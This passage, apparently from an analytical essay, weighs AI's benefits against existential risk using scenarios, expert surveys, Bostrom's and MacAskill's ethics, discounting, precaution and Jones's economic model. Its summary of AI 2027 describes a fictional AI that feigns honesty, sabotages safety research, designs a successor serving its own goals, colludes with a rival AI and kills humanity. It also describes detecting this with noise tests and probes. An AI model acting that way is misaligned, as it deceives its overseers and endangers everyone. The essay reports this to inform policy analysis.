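Superintelligence: 0.80 × 2.00 = 1.60.

The average of the two scenarios is 1.31. An analyst who combined the average risk, 10%, with the average improvement, 51%, would get 0.90 × 1.51, or about 1.36. The error is larger when people combine figures from different scenarios to suit their views. An enthusiast who combines the safety of modest AI with the benefits of superintelligence gets 2.00, and a pessimist who combines the danger of superintelligence with the benefits of modest AI gets about 0.82.

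Amodei's two essays show how benefits and dangers can come from the same capabilities. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) considers what could go wrong with the powerful AI described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI's knowledge of biology, which cures diseases in the earlier essay, could also help a lone attacker make a biological weapon. He hopes for economic growth from machines that can do people's work, but warns that they could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He hopes that democracies will use a lead in AI to spread freedom, but fears that whoever has that lead could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power permanently. He also discusses AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

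However, Amodei does not describe the benefits and the dangers unfolding over the same years. A safeguard against biological weapons might block some legitimate medical research, for instance, and companies that share the gains widely might have less money for the next model. A single scenario with both the benefits and the safeguards would have to include these tradeoffs.

### Two endings for one story

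The best-known attempt to do this is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which tells one story up to October 2027 and then gives it two endings. OpenBrain, an invented American company, uses AI systems to do more and more of its research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 also has the wrong goals. In training, the company rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only on a fairly narrow range of questions, so it learned to appear honest on the rest.

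OpenBrain's safety team notices that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to them, as if they had been devoting some of their ability to sabotaging the work. Probes of the system's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. After a whistleblower leaks these findings, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Some researchers want to stop, while others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to stop in the other.

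In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, if the committee votes to continue, the company makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem unsolved. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI, and helps design a joint successor that both countries believe will serve humanity. In mid-2030, this joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

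If the committee votes to slow down, the company cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. Outside experts question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but researchers can see what it is plotting and use what they learn to train a trustworthy successor. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, the United States and China make a deal, and people start to settle the solar system.

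For about two years, ordinary people would have trouble telling these endings apart. In both, new medicines arrive every week, the economy grows very fast, and AI systems manage unemployment so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. In the ending where everyone dies, most diseases are curable and poverty has ended by 2029, and people mock the researchers who predicted disaster. Visible benefits are therefore poor evidence that powerful AI is safe, because a system trying to gain people's trust would have good reason to provide them.

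An analyst should still count benefits that people enjoy before a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner allow for this by modelling both extinction as soon as AI takes over and extinction some time later. But two years of benefits are small compared with the 40 years of life the average person would otherwise have left.

The good ending requires six things besides a favorable vote, so it may be less likely than the close vote makes it look. Agent-4 must fail to resist when the company restricts it, and the researchers must find a training method that works within about three months. The government must bring the rival American companies into one project, no committee member may seize power, and China must not start a war. Finally, the superintelligent system must be trustworthy, although by then the human researchers can no longer check this for themselves. If the vote has an even chance of going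 the right way and each of the six conditions is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 13%. These percentages are invented, and the true ones might be much higher or lower.

The two endings are also hard to compare because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote them in different ways. They wrote the disastrous ending first, by repeatedly asking what seemed most plausible next. They then wrote the other to show a more hopeful way the story could end, which took several attempts. They say they prefer the vote to slow down but do not recommend everything that follows it.

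The disastrous ending also contains many details that are unlikely to come true together, such as the secret bargain, the date and the weapon. Readers easily miss this because details make a story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a politically active woman called Linda to students, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reader who wants a probability from *AI 2027* should therefore ask how likely people are to lose control of AI in any way. The plot can help by suggesting ways the reader had not thought of, but its vividness does not make losing control more likely.

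In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the AI in the scenario's disastrous ending gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. A world that can cure most diseases should also be much better at detecting a new virus and protecting people from it. This good objection comes from taking the story's benefits seriously, but its strength depends on who controls the defences. If the AI that plans the attack also runs the laboratories and hospitals, as it more or less does in the story, better medicine will not save anyone. Defences run by several independent systems might.

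The objection to the good ending is that it gives a few people too much power. After the vote to slow down, 10 to 20 company leaders and officials control the most powerful AI in the world, and a world government eventually forms under obvious American control. Kokotajlo and colleagues think most people in this future would find it very positive compared with what they expected in 2025. But Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the group's next scenario, describe the choice in *AI 2027* as between extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". Even Scott Alexander, who helped write it, calls the two outcomes "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the small group ruled badly and nobody could remove it, the good ending would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

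### Survival and flourishing

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research group Forethought, written mainly by William MacAskill, starts from this possibility that humanity survives but does much less well than it could. MacAskill divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value = probability of survival × average value if humanity survives

MacAskill measures the value of surviving on a scale where 1 is the best future that humanity could realistically achieve and 0 is as bad as extinction. If the probability of survival is 0.8 and the average value of surviving is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Ending all extinction risk would raise it to 0.10, while doubling the value of surviving would raise it to 0.16. He concludes that people who care about the long-term future should spend more effort on making it good, in addition to preventing extinction.

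The conclusion relies on rating a rich, peaceful and healthy world at only 0.1. MacAskill argues that such a world could still contain an enormous moral mistake. Many people in the past thought slavery was normal, and a future society might be just as wrong about how it treats animals or conscious computer programs, or how it uses the resources of space. One serious failure might remove most of the value even if everything else went well. Several smaller failures could have a similar effect. If the value of the future were the product of five independent factors, and humanity achieved 0.6 on each, the result would be 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

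People who think a free and prosperous world is already close to the best possible would replace 0.1 with about 0.9. The expected value would then be 0.72. Ending extinction risk would raise it to 0.90, while making the surviving world perfect would raise it only to 0.80, so preventing extinction would matter more. Philosophers disagree about whether a future with a million times as many happy people is close to a million times as good, and the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 depends partly on the answer.

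Another objection is that nobody knows how to improve the distant future. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about what an excellent civilisation would look like, and those who are sure they know might impose their mistakes on everyone else. Later generations could also correct many failings, but only if humanity survives. MacAskill replies that AI might let the first people who control it lock in their values for a very long time, so waiting would not help. On the original figures, raising the value of surviving from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending all extinction risk. This makes small improvements very attractive, but a small mistake could also do great harm.

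Actions that affect either the probability of survival or the value of surviving often affect both. If a world government ended all extinction risk but lowered the value of surviving from 0.1 to 0.07, the expected value would fall from 0.08 to 0.07. An analyst who considered only extinction risk would call this policy a complete success.

### Good scenarios that skip the transition

Describing a pleasant world is much easier than explaining how people got there. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest that asked entrants to do both. They had to describe a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI, where technology was advancing quickly and no great catastrophe had happened. They had to submit short stories about daily life and an artwork or other piece of media, along with a timeline of events for every year from 2022 and answers to questions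 about how the world had dealt with particular problems.

The timeline was the most useful requirement, because it is hard to write "in 2034 everyone agreed to share the technology" without wondering why they would. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, a prizewinning entry, better forecasting and new political institutions help the world cooperate. The contest rules required a happy outcome, so the entries are not evidence of how likely one is, though they may suggest what would have to go right.

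The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since written a much longer scenario of this kind. *AI 2040*, which its writers call a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the American government makes only good decisions in this story, while every other government pursues its own interests as it normally would. In the mid-2030s both countries pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on medicine, the economy and making superintelligence safe.

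This scenario includes large benefits during the delay. Every American receives a share of the gains from AI, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander says that those who favour the fastest development might hope for a cure for cancer by 2050, whereas this slow world would have one by 2035. Kokotajlo similarly told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people must avoid the risks to get the abundance.

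Alexander's comparison depends on how powerful AI would otherwise be by the 2030s. If he is right that the alternative is superintelligence within a few years, a slower path could still bring faster medical progress than almost anyone now expects. If AI is advancing much more slowly than he thinks, the genius-level systems would not arrive on time and neither scenario would bring the promised benefits. He accepts this, and says he would then be wrong about everything.

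*AI 2040* covers the transition, including inspections of data centres, a search for hidden computer chips and reasons why the treaty might collapse if the delay lasted too long. The least convincing part is the politics. Alexander expects readers to doubt that politicians would suddenly make such good decisions, and explains that the group imagines trustworthy AI advisers convincing voters and governments of which policies will work. Better forecasts also improve politics in *Peace Through Prophecy*, and both scenarios require people to believe the forecasts and act on them even when they would prefer not to. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is reasonable for a recommendation, but an analyst who uses the scenario to estimate the benefits of a slowdown must also estimate how likely governments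 are to follow the plan, and what would happen if they followed only half of it.

### What experts expect on both sides

Surveys can show whether people who study AI expect good outcomes, bad outcomes or a mixture. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. They were asked to divide 100% probability among five possible long-term effects on humanity. The table gives the average answers for all respondents and for two of the groups (people who attended conferences on AGI, and the field's most cited researchers).

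| Long-term effect on humanity | Everyone | AGI conference participants | Most cited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 28% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 25% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 12% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 8% |

The conference participants gave both extremes higher probabilities than the most cited researchers did, for a combined 52% compared with 28%. This fits the idea that people who expect AI to be very powerful expect both larger benefits and larger dangers, although the groups also differ in other ways.

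The overall averages depend on who replied. About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, and many of them were already interested in these questions. If the four groups had been weighted equally, the average for an extremely good outcome would have stayed at 24%, but the average for existential catastrophe would have fallen from 18% to 14%. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed a lot since 2013.

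AI Impacts later put similar questions to a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Many researchers on each side therefore thought the other outcome was a serious possibility, and most of the disagreement was about how likely each outcome was.

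These probabilities don't measure how good an "extremely good" outcome would be. An analyst might value a neutral outcome at 1, a good one at 1.1, a bad one at 0.9 and an existential catastrophe at 0. If a world without such AI is also worth 1, the expected value under Müller and Bostrom's overall averages is higher than that only if an extremely good outcome is worth more than about 1.7.

Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Someone can expect good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones, as 68% of respondents did, and still believe that slower progress would improve the odds. Likewise, a pessimist has no reason to want a delay if they think it would achieve nothing or would let a less careful developer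 take the lead.

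## Deciding whose benefits count and whether extinction risk may be traded for them

Developing superintelligence more slowly and safely would mean that some people die before it could save them, but it would make later generations more likely to exist. Analysts who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to wait. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which in practice means people already alive.

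### Lives lost for every second of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with what looks like an argument for hurrying. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people living good lives, and the waste continues until humanity settles space. To estimate the loss, he considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that the energy of one star could run computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If simulated brains can have experiences like ours, the number of people who could live at any one time is

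10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also calculates the loss with 10 billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then prevents more than 10 trillion lives.

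Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should make reducing existential risk their overwhelming priority, even though on these figures bringing technology forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity. Humanity might never settle space at all, and an existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of a very long future, far more than a delay would. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point less existential risk adds 1% of that, or ten million years, to its expected length, so it would be worth delaying settlement by ten million years to achieve it. A delay of ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just one part in 100 million.

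The argument supports delay only if delay makes humanity more likely to settle space eventually. If other technologies carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, so the delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than that. If humanity needed a technology to settle space, permanently banning it would lose most of this future as surely as extinction would.

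### If only living people count

For the person-affecting view, Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003 would then lose about 40 years of life to extinction, for a total of 240 billion years. He calls this a large disaster but puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should therefore care a lot about existential risk, but need not put it above everything else.

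The calculation changes if some people now alive might see ageing cured. Bostrom thinks putting the chance of that below about 1% would be overconfident. If a cure led to perhaps billions of years of excellent life, even a 1% chance would be extremely valuable. But people now alive would benefit only if they lived until it arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance the danger of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe, and has much more reason to want faster progress than someone with the impersonal view.

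About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would stop ageing for everyone who lived to see it, and that waiting would remove a 1% risk that it killed everyone. Each year of waiting would then deprive 0.75% of people of the long life that everyone would lose in the catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile for up to 1 ÷ 0.75 years, or about 16 months, whereas on the impersonal view it is worthwhile for up to ten million years. Bostrom (2026) develops this kind of calculation in models that include differences between old and young and between rich and poor.

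The answer depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, a catastrophe would take about 60 years of life from the average person, while waiting would take at most about 20 from each person who died in the meantime. Waiting around four years would then be worthwhile.

### Whether possible people count

Bostrom explains that this approach leaves out everyone who will be born later, even though many of them certainly will exist, because any decision with large effects also changes who meets whom and when they have children. A century from now, a world that built superintelligence quickly would contain almost entirely different people from a world that waited. Nobody born in one would have been better or worse off in the other, because they wouldn't have existed there.

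The person-affecting view fits the common intuition that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, failing to bring about the 10³⁸ lives is not a loss.

But suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and it poisons people 300 years later. A safer policy would have led to different people being born, so if the victims' lives are still worth living, the careless policy has made nobody worse off. Most people would still say it was wrong. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it suggests that future people matter whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom's argument also requires that it be a tragedy if trillions more people never exist, and someone can want the people living 300 years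 from now to be healthy without believing that. Counting every possible happy life also has the awkward consequence that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

Another objection is that possible lives count but AI does not threaten them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* contrasts AI with an asteroid, which might leave a lifeless planet. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could settle space themselves. If their civilisation were as valuable as ours, a takeover would kill everyone alive, but the value of settling space would not be lost.

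This objection weakens Bostrom's argument only if the AI civilisation is worth nearly as much as the human one. If it is worth half as much, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is still worth a delay of five million years. The same reduction would justify a ten-year delay even if the AI civilisation were worth only one part in a million less. The objection is stronger if nobody can tell which civilisation would be better, because the expected difference might then be zero or even favour the AI. Which would be better depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious and what they would care about.

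### Discounting and the length of the future

A discount rate is the yearly percentage an analyst uses to give later benefits less weight than present ones. At 3% a year, saving 100 lives a century from now counts the same as saving about five today, because 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰ is about 5.2.

Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years does not hold if the future is discounted at even a very low rate. At 3%, a year's delay reduces the present value of the whole future by about 3%, so the same cut in risk is worth a delay of only about four months. At 0.1%, it is worth ten years. Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion that the waste is enormous, and that may well be true.

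Whether future benefits should be discounted depends on the reason for discounting them. Economists discount money partly because they expect people to be richer later, so an extra £100 will matter less to them. This does not justify valuing a life less because it comes later. Some economists also apply "pure time preference", which counts wellbeing for less simply because it is in the future. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this in ethics, and it is hard to see why a child's pain should matter less because the child is born in 2150.

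A better reason to discount the future is that it might not happen. With a constant existential hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. Reducing today's risk by one percentage point then adds about ten years, the same result as a discount rate of 0.1%. Bostrom's billion years therefore require the hazard to become extremely low after the dangerous period. This is plausible for a civilisation spread across many stars, since no single disaster could easily reach them all, but it is an additional assumption.

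### Doubt about tiny changes to huge futures

With a billion years at stake, an official could justify almost any policy by claiming that it reduces existential risk by one part in 100 million. Nobody could check that figure, and someone else could claim with equal confidence that the policy increases the risk by the same amount.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how likely it is that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. He thinks most people can't sensibly say more than that the probability is above 0% and below 100%. If nobody can estimate that probability, nobody can say whether a policy has changed it by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a good reason to be suspicious of claims about such small changes.

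This doubt applies less to large changes in risk over the next few decades. If a safety test lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 9%, the reduction is not tiny, though it may be hard to measure. The doubt also applies to the person-affecting argument for speed, where Bostrom multiplies a 1% chance by billions of years of life. An analyst who dismisses the first calculation as too speculative should dismiss the second too.

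### Whether earlier progress has lasting value

Bostrom's loss per second assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, for example when the stars burn out. Toby Ord examines this assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He asks whether bringing all progress forward by a year would also bring forward the end of humanity. To compare the two cases, he treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of quality of life over time, an approach he sets out more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

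Suppose that humanity lasts only four years, and that the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3 and 4.

No change: 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

Progress a year earlier, same end date: 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14.

Progress a year earlier, end a year earlier: 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

In the second case people skip the worst year and gain an extra one at the highest level, while in the third they skip the worst year without gaining another. Ord expects the end date to stay fixed if the cause is something like an asteroid or the death of the sun, but to come earlier if progress leads to the end, for instance through an invention that makes extinction inevitable. He does not say which is more likely, but notes that natural extinction risk is low and that progress seems to be adding larger risks.

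This is a serious gap in the usual argument for faster progress, because centuries of rising living standards can't show whether progress will eventually shorten humanity's future. But it doesn't mean that people should slow AI down, because Ord's calculation is about moving everything forward together, including medicine, institutions and moral ideas, while a race to superintelligence speeds up one technology relative to the others. He calls a deliberate change of this kind "differential progress", and its value depends on which parts speed up. He also says that his argument doesn't settle whether progress is better than no progress, so it doesn't support giving up AI for good.

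People alive now may gain from faster progress even when humanity as a whole loses. Someone who lives through only the first two years of the example gets 1 + 2 = 3 without faster progress and 2 + 3 = 5 with it, whichever way humanity ends.

### Requiring the risk to be negligible first

All these calculations assume that large enough benefits can justify a chance of extinction. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reject this assumption at the level of risk they expect. They say the benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, for example below 0.001% per century, and that developers should proceed slowly and carefully until they are. They think the usual comparison with a new drug fails because a drug's side effects harm some patients, while extinction affects everyone and is permanent. Some accelerationists, who want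 AI developed as fast as possible, argue that humanity loses a galaxy with every year of delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct.

If the risk is now 10%, it has to fall 10,000-fold to reach 0.001%, or one in 100,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, so AI would have to be about ten times safer than nature. Airlines can demonstrate very low risks because they have records of millions of flights, but nobody can test superintelligence that way. The threshold might therefore require a delay of unknown length.

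Neither of the earlier calculations leads to this threshold. If the future lasts a billion years, removing a remaining risk of 0.001% would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. If only living people count and superintelligence would cure ageing, a one-year delay to remove the same risk would do 750 times as much harm as good. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on how much danger some people may impose on others, like the safety limits for dams and reactors. But it considers only AI's own risk, so in the earlier example, where AI carried a 2% risk but halved the danger from other technologies, it would forbid AI even though AI made an existential catastrophe less likely overall.

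### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Druzin and colleagues base their legal case for regulating AI on the precautionary principle. They argue that the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which refers to "cost-effective measures", does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. To be cost-effective, a government only has to choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety. Under cost-benefit analysis, it also has to ask whether that level is worth everything given up to reach it, including earlier access to any cures that are delayed.

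They also discuss a stronger version of the principle, which would require developers to prove that their products are safe. They think this makes sense for AI because developers have most of the relevant information, but they concede that it still lacks enough international support. This version could block any AI whose safety nobody can prove, whereas the weak version only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse not to act.

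Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein in support, saying that he does not advocate cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophe. His earlier work partly supports this reading. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible. In *Laws of Fear*, he argues that the general principle is incoherent because precautions create dangers of their own, but he keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. In that book's chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, Sunstein (2005) says that when regulators can't assign probabilities, they "might well do best" to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

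Sunstein's 2024 article, which discusses AI directly, is less helpful to them. He thinks maximin makes most sense when people give up little by following it, a condition he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. AI does not obviously meet that condition, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He therefore recommends a rough cost-benefit test of maximin itself, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. For example, a technology might bring benefits of up to $2 billion a year or losses of up to $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, but Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably allow it if a $10 million loss is not a big deal.

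With superintelligence, the worst case is extinction, so the answer to the first question supports precaution about as strongly as it could. Answering the second still requires an estimate of the benefits. Maximin may not rank the two options if humanity could also die out without AI, because both then have the same worst case.

Sunstein also recommends using a range when there is no single probability. In the earlier example where AI makes the future 50% better, building it breaks even at a risk of about 33%. If the risk is known only to be between 1% and 20%, someone using expected value can decide to build, because the whole range is below the break-even point. A range of 10% to 60% includes that point, so it gives no clear answer. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, made a similar case for keeping cost-benefit analysis in a lecture on human extinction published by the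 Australian Treasury (2026). He accepted that unknown probabilities make expected value harder to use, but thought that abandoning the method would remove a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

### Consent and the deaths caused by waiting

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out that the patient can refuse the operation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence without being asked. They argue that fairness requires her to receive a share of the benefits if things go well. Ordinary compensation would not work because nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction.

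People can share in the benefits of AI without having consented to its risks. A surgeon who operates on someone against their will has wronged them even if the operation succeeds. But if everyone had to agree, any one of 8 billion people could stop developers from building superintelligence or governments from banning it. People already accept some risks that others impose on them without asking. For example, anyone who lives under a flight path faces some risk that a plane will crash into their house. This seems acceptable because the risk is very small, most people benefit from air travel, and voters can demand stricter rules.

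An AI project with a 10% risk of killing everyone would fail the first of these conditions by a huge margin. It would also fail the last for most of the world, because people in Azerbaijan, for example, can't vote on American or Chinese law. An international agreement would come closer to consent, although children and future generations would still have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues add that advanced AI could undermine consent if someone built a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Any agreement would therefore mean more if people reached it before such systems existed.

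People who are dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a delay either. At 62 million deaths a year, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, which is roughly the expected number of deaths from a 7.5% risk of extinction. The 620 million figure is an upper limit on the lives lost by waiting, because superintelligence would not save everyone.

Someone who opposes trading extinction risk for benefits can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them. An ambulance driver, for instance, may not run over a pedestrian to reach two patients sooner. This is a good defence of a company's decision not to build superintelligence. It is a less convincing defence of a government ban, because a ban stops others from attempting a rescue. Still, governments often forbid people to endanger some in order to help others. For example, a doctor may not test a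 promising drug on patients who have refused it.

A delay also leaves the survivors free to change their minds. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A temporary pause might provide such an option, since humanity could still build superintelligence afterwards but could not undo its extinction. But deaths during the pause are irreversible too, which counts against pausing.

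Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn list qualities that people with many different values should want from AI policy, including caution about safety, rather than choosing between these positions. They ask for "expeditious progress", meaning that humanity eventually develops safe superintelligence and that useful products reach people soon. People alive now would then have a chance to benefit. They say that how much weight to give to speed depends on a person's values.

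They also ask for "universal benefit", so that everyone alive at the transition receives something in return for the risk. They calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Sharing this much would cost such a rich world little, but the people or companies in control might still refuse. Governments could agree on the shares in advance, while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first and each government therefore has reason to insure itself against losing the race. But if they postponed development until they had agreed, some of the people they meant to compensate would die during the negotiations.

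## Calculating how much risk the benefits would justify

The earlier examples assumed that successful AI would make the future 2% or 50% better. Economists try to estimate the size of that improvement from how much people already value money and staying alive. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that a journal published the following year. Jones tries to find out which assumptions determine whether humanity should build advanced AI, without trying to settle the question itself.

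### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow at rate g and carries a constant hazard rate of extinction, δ. Society uses AI for T years and then stops. By then, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

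Another year of AI raises consumption by g, but exposes everyone to a probability δ of dying. It is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, to someone who consumes c a year. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g ÷ δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out of this rule, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

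Jones bases v on the value of a statistical life, the amount policymakers use to value preventing one death. Economists infer it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American estimates are around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Dividing this by average annual consumption of about $40,000 gives a v of about 6.

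Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If the hazard is 1% a year, g ÷ δ is 10, which is more than 6, so society should start using the AI. If the hazard is 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5, so society should never use it. The break-even hazard is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

Jones says these hazard rates are "completely made up", and a realistic growth rate is almost as hard to choose. AI that raised growth to only 5% would not be worth a 1% hazard. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks machines still cannot do, will probably delay the large gains. They may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking only one link. If he is right, g ÷ δ could be well below 10 in the early years of advanced AI.

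### How quickly extra money loses its value

How long society should run the AI depends on how fast v rises as people get richer. Economists describe this with the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as one has more of it. Jones uses a standard formula for utility, a number for how good a year of life is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1

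Being dead has a utility of zero. Jones sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 at that level. The table shows the results if AI brings 10% growth and a 1% hazard. In each row, society stops when v reaches 10.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at the end | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
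| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold (e⁴). That takes 40 years, and the cumulative hazard of 0.4 gives a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. Jones does not calculate the case where γ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner regard as realistic, but his formula gives about eight years of AI and an 8% risk of extinction.

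The gamble in the first row shows why γ matters so much. When γ is 1, utility is 6 today and 10 for someone 55 times richer. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than 6, so the gamble is worth taking. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the same increase in wealth raises it only from 6 to 6.98. A two-thirds chance of 6.98 is worth about 4.7, which is so far below 6 that accepting the gamble would be a serious mistake.

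Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today. Faster growth therefore has little effect on how long society should run the AI, which is 5 years if AI raises growth to 30% and 4.5 years if it raises growth to 10%. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and society should run the faster AI for 80 years, at a total risk of 55%.

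A lower hazard rate also has little effect on how much total risk society should accept. Hinton's figure of 10% over 30 years corresponds to about 0.35% a year. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, society should then run the AI for about 14 years rather than 4.5, but the total risk is still about 5%. The made-up hazard rates do, however, matter a great deal to whether society should start running the AI.

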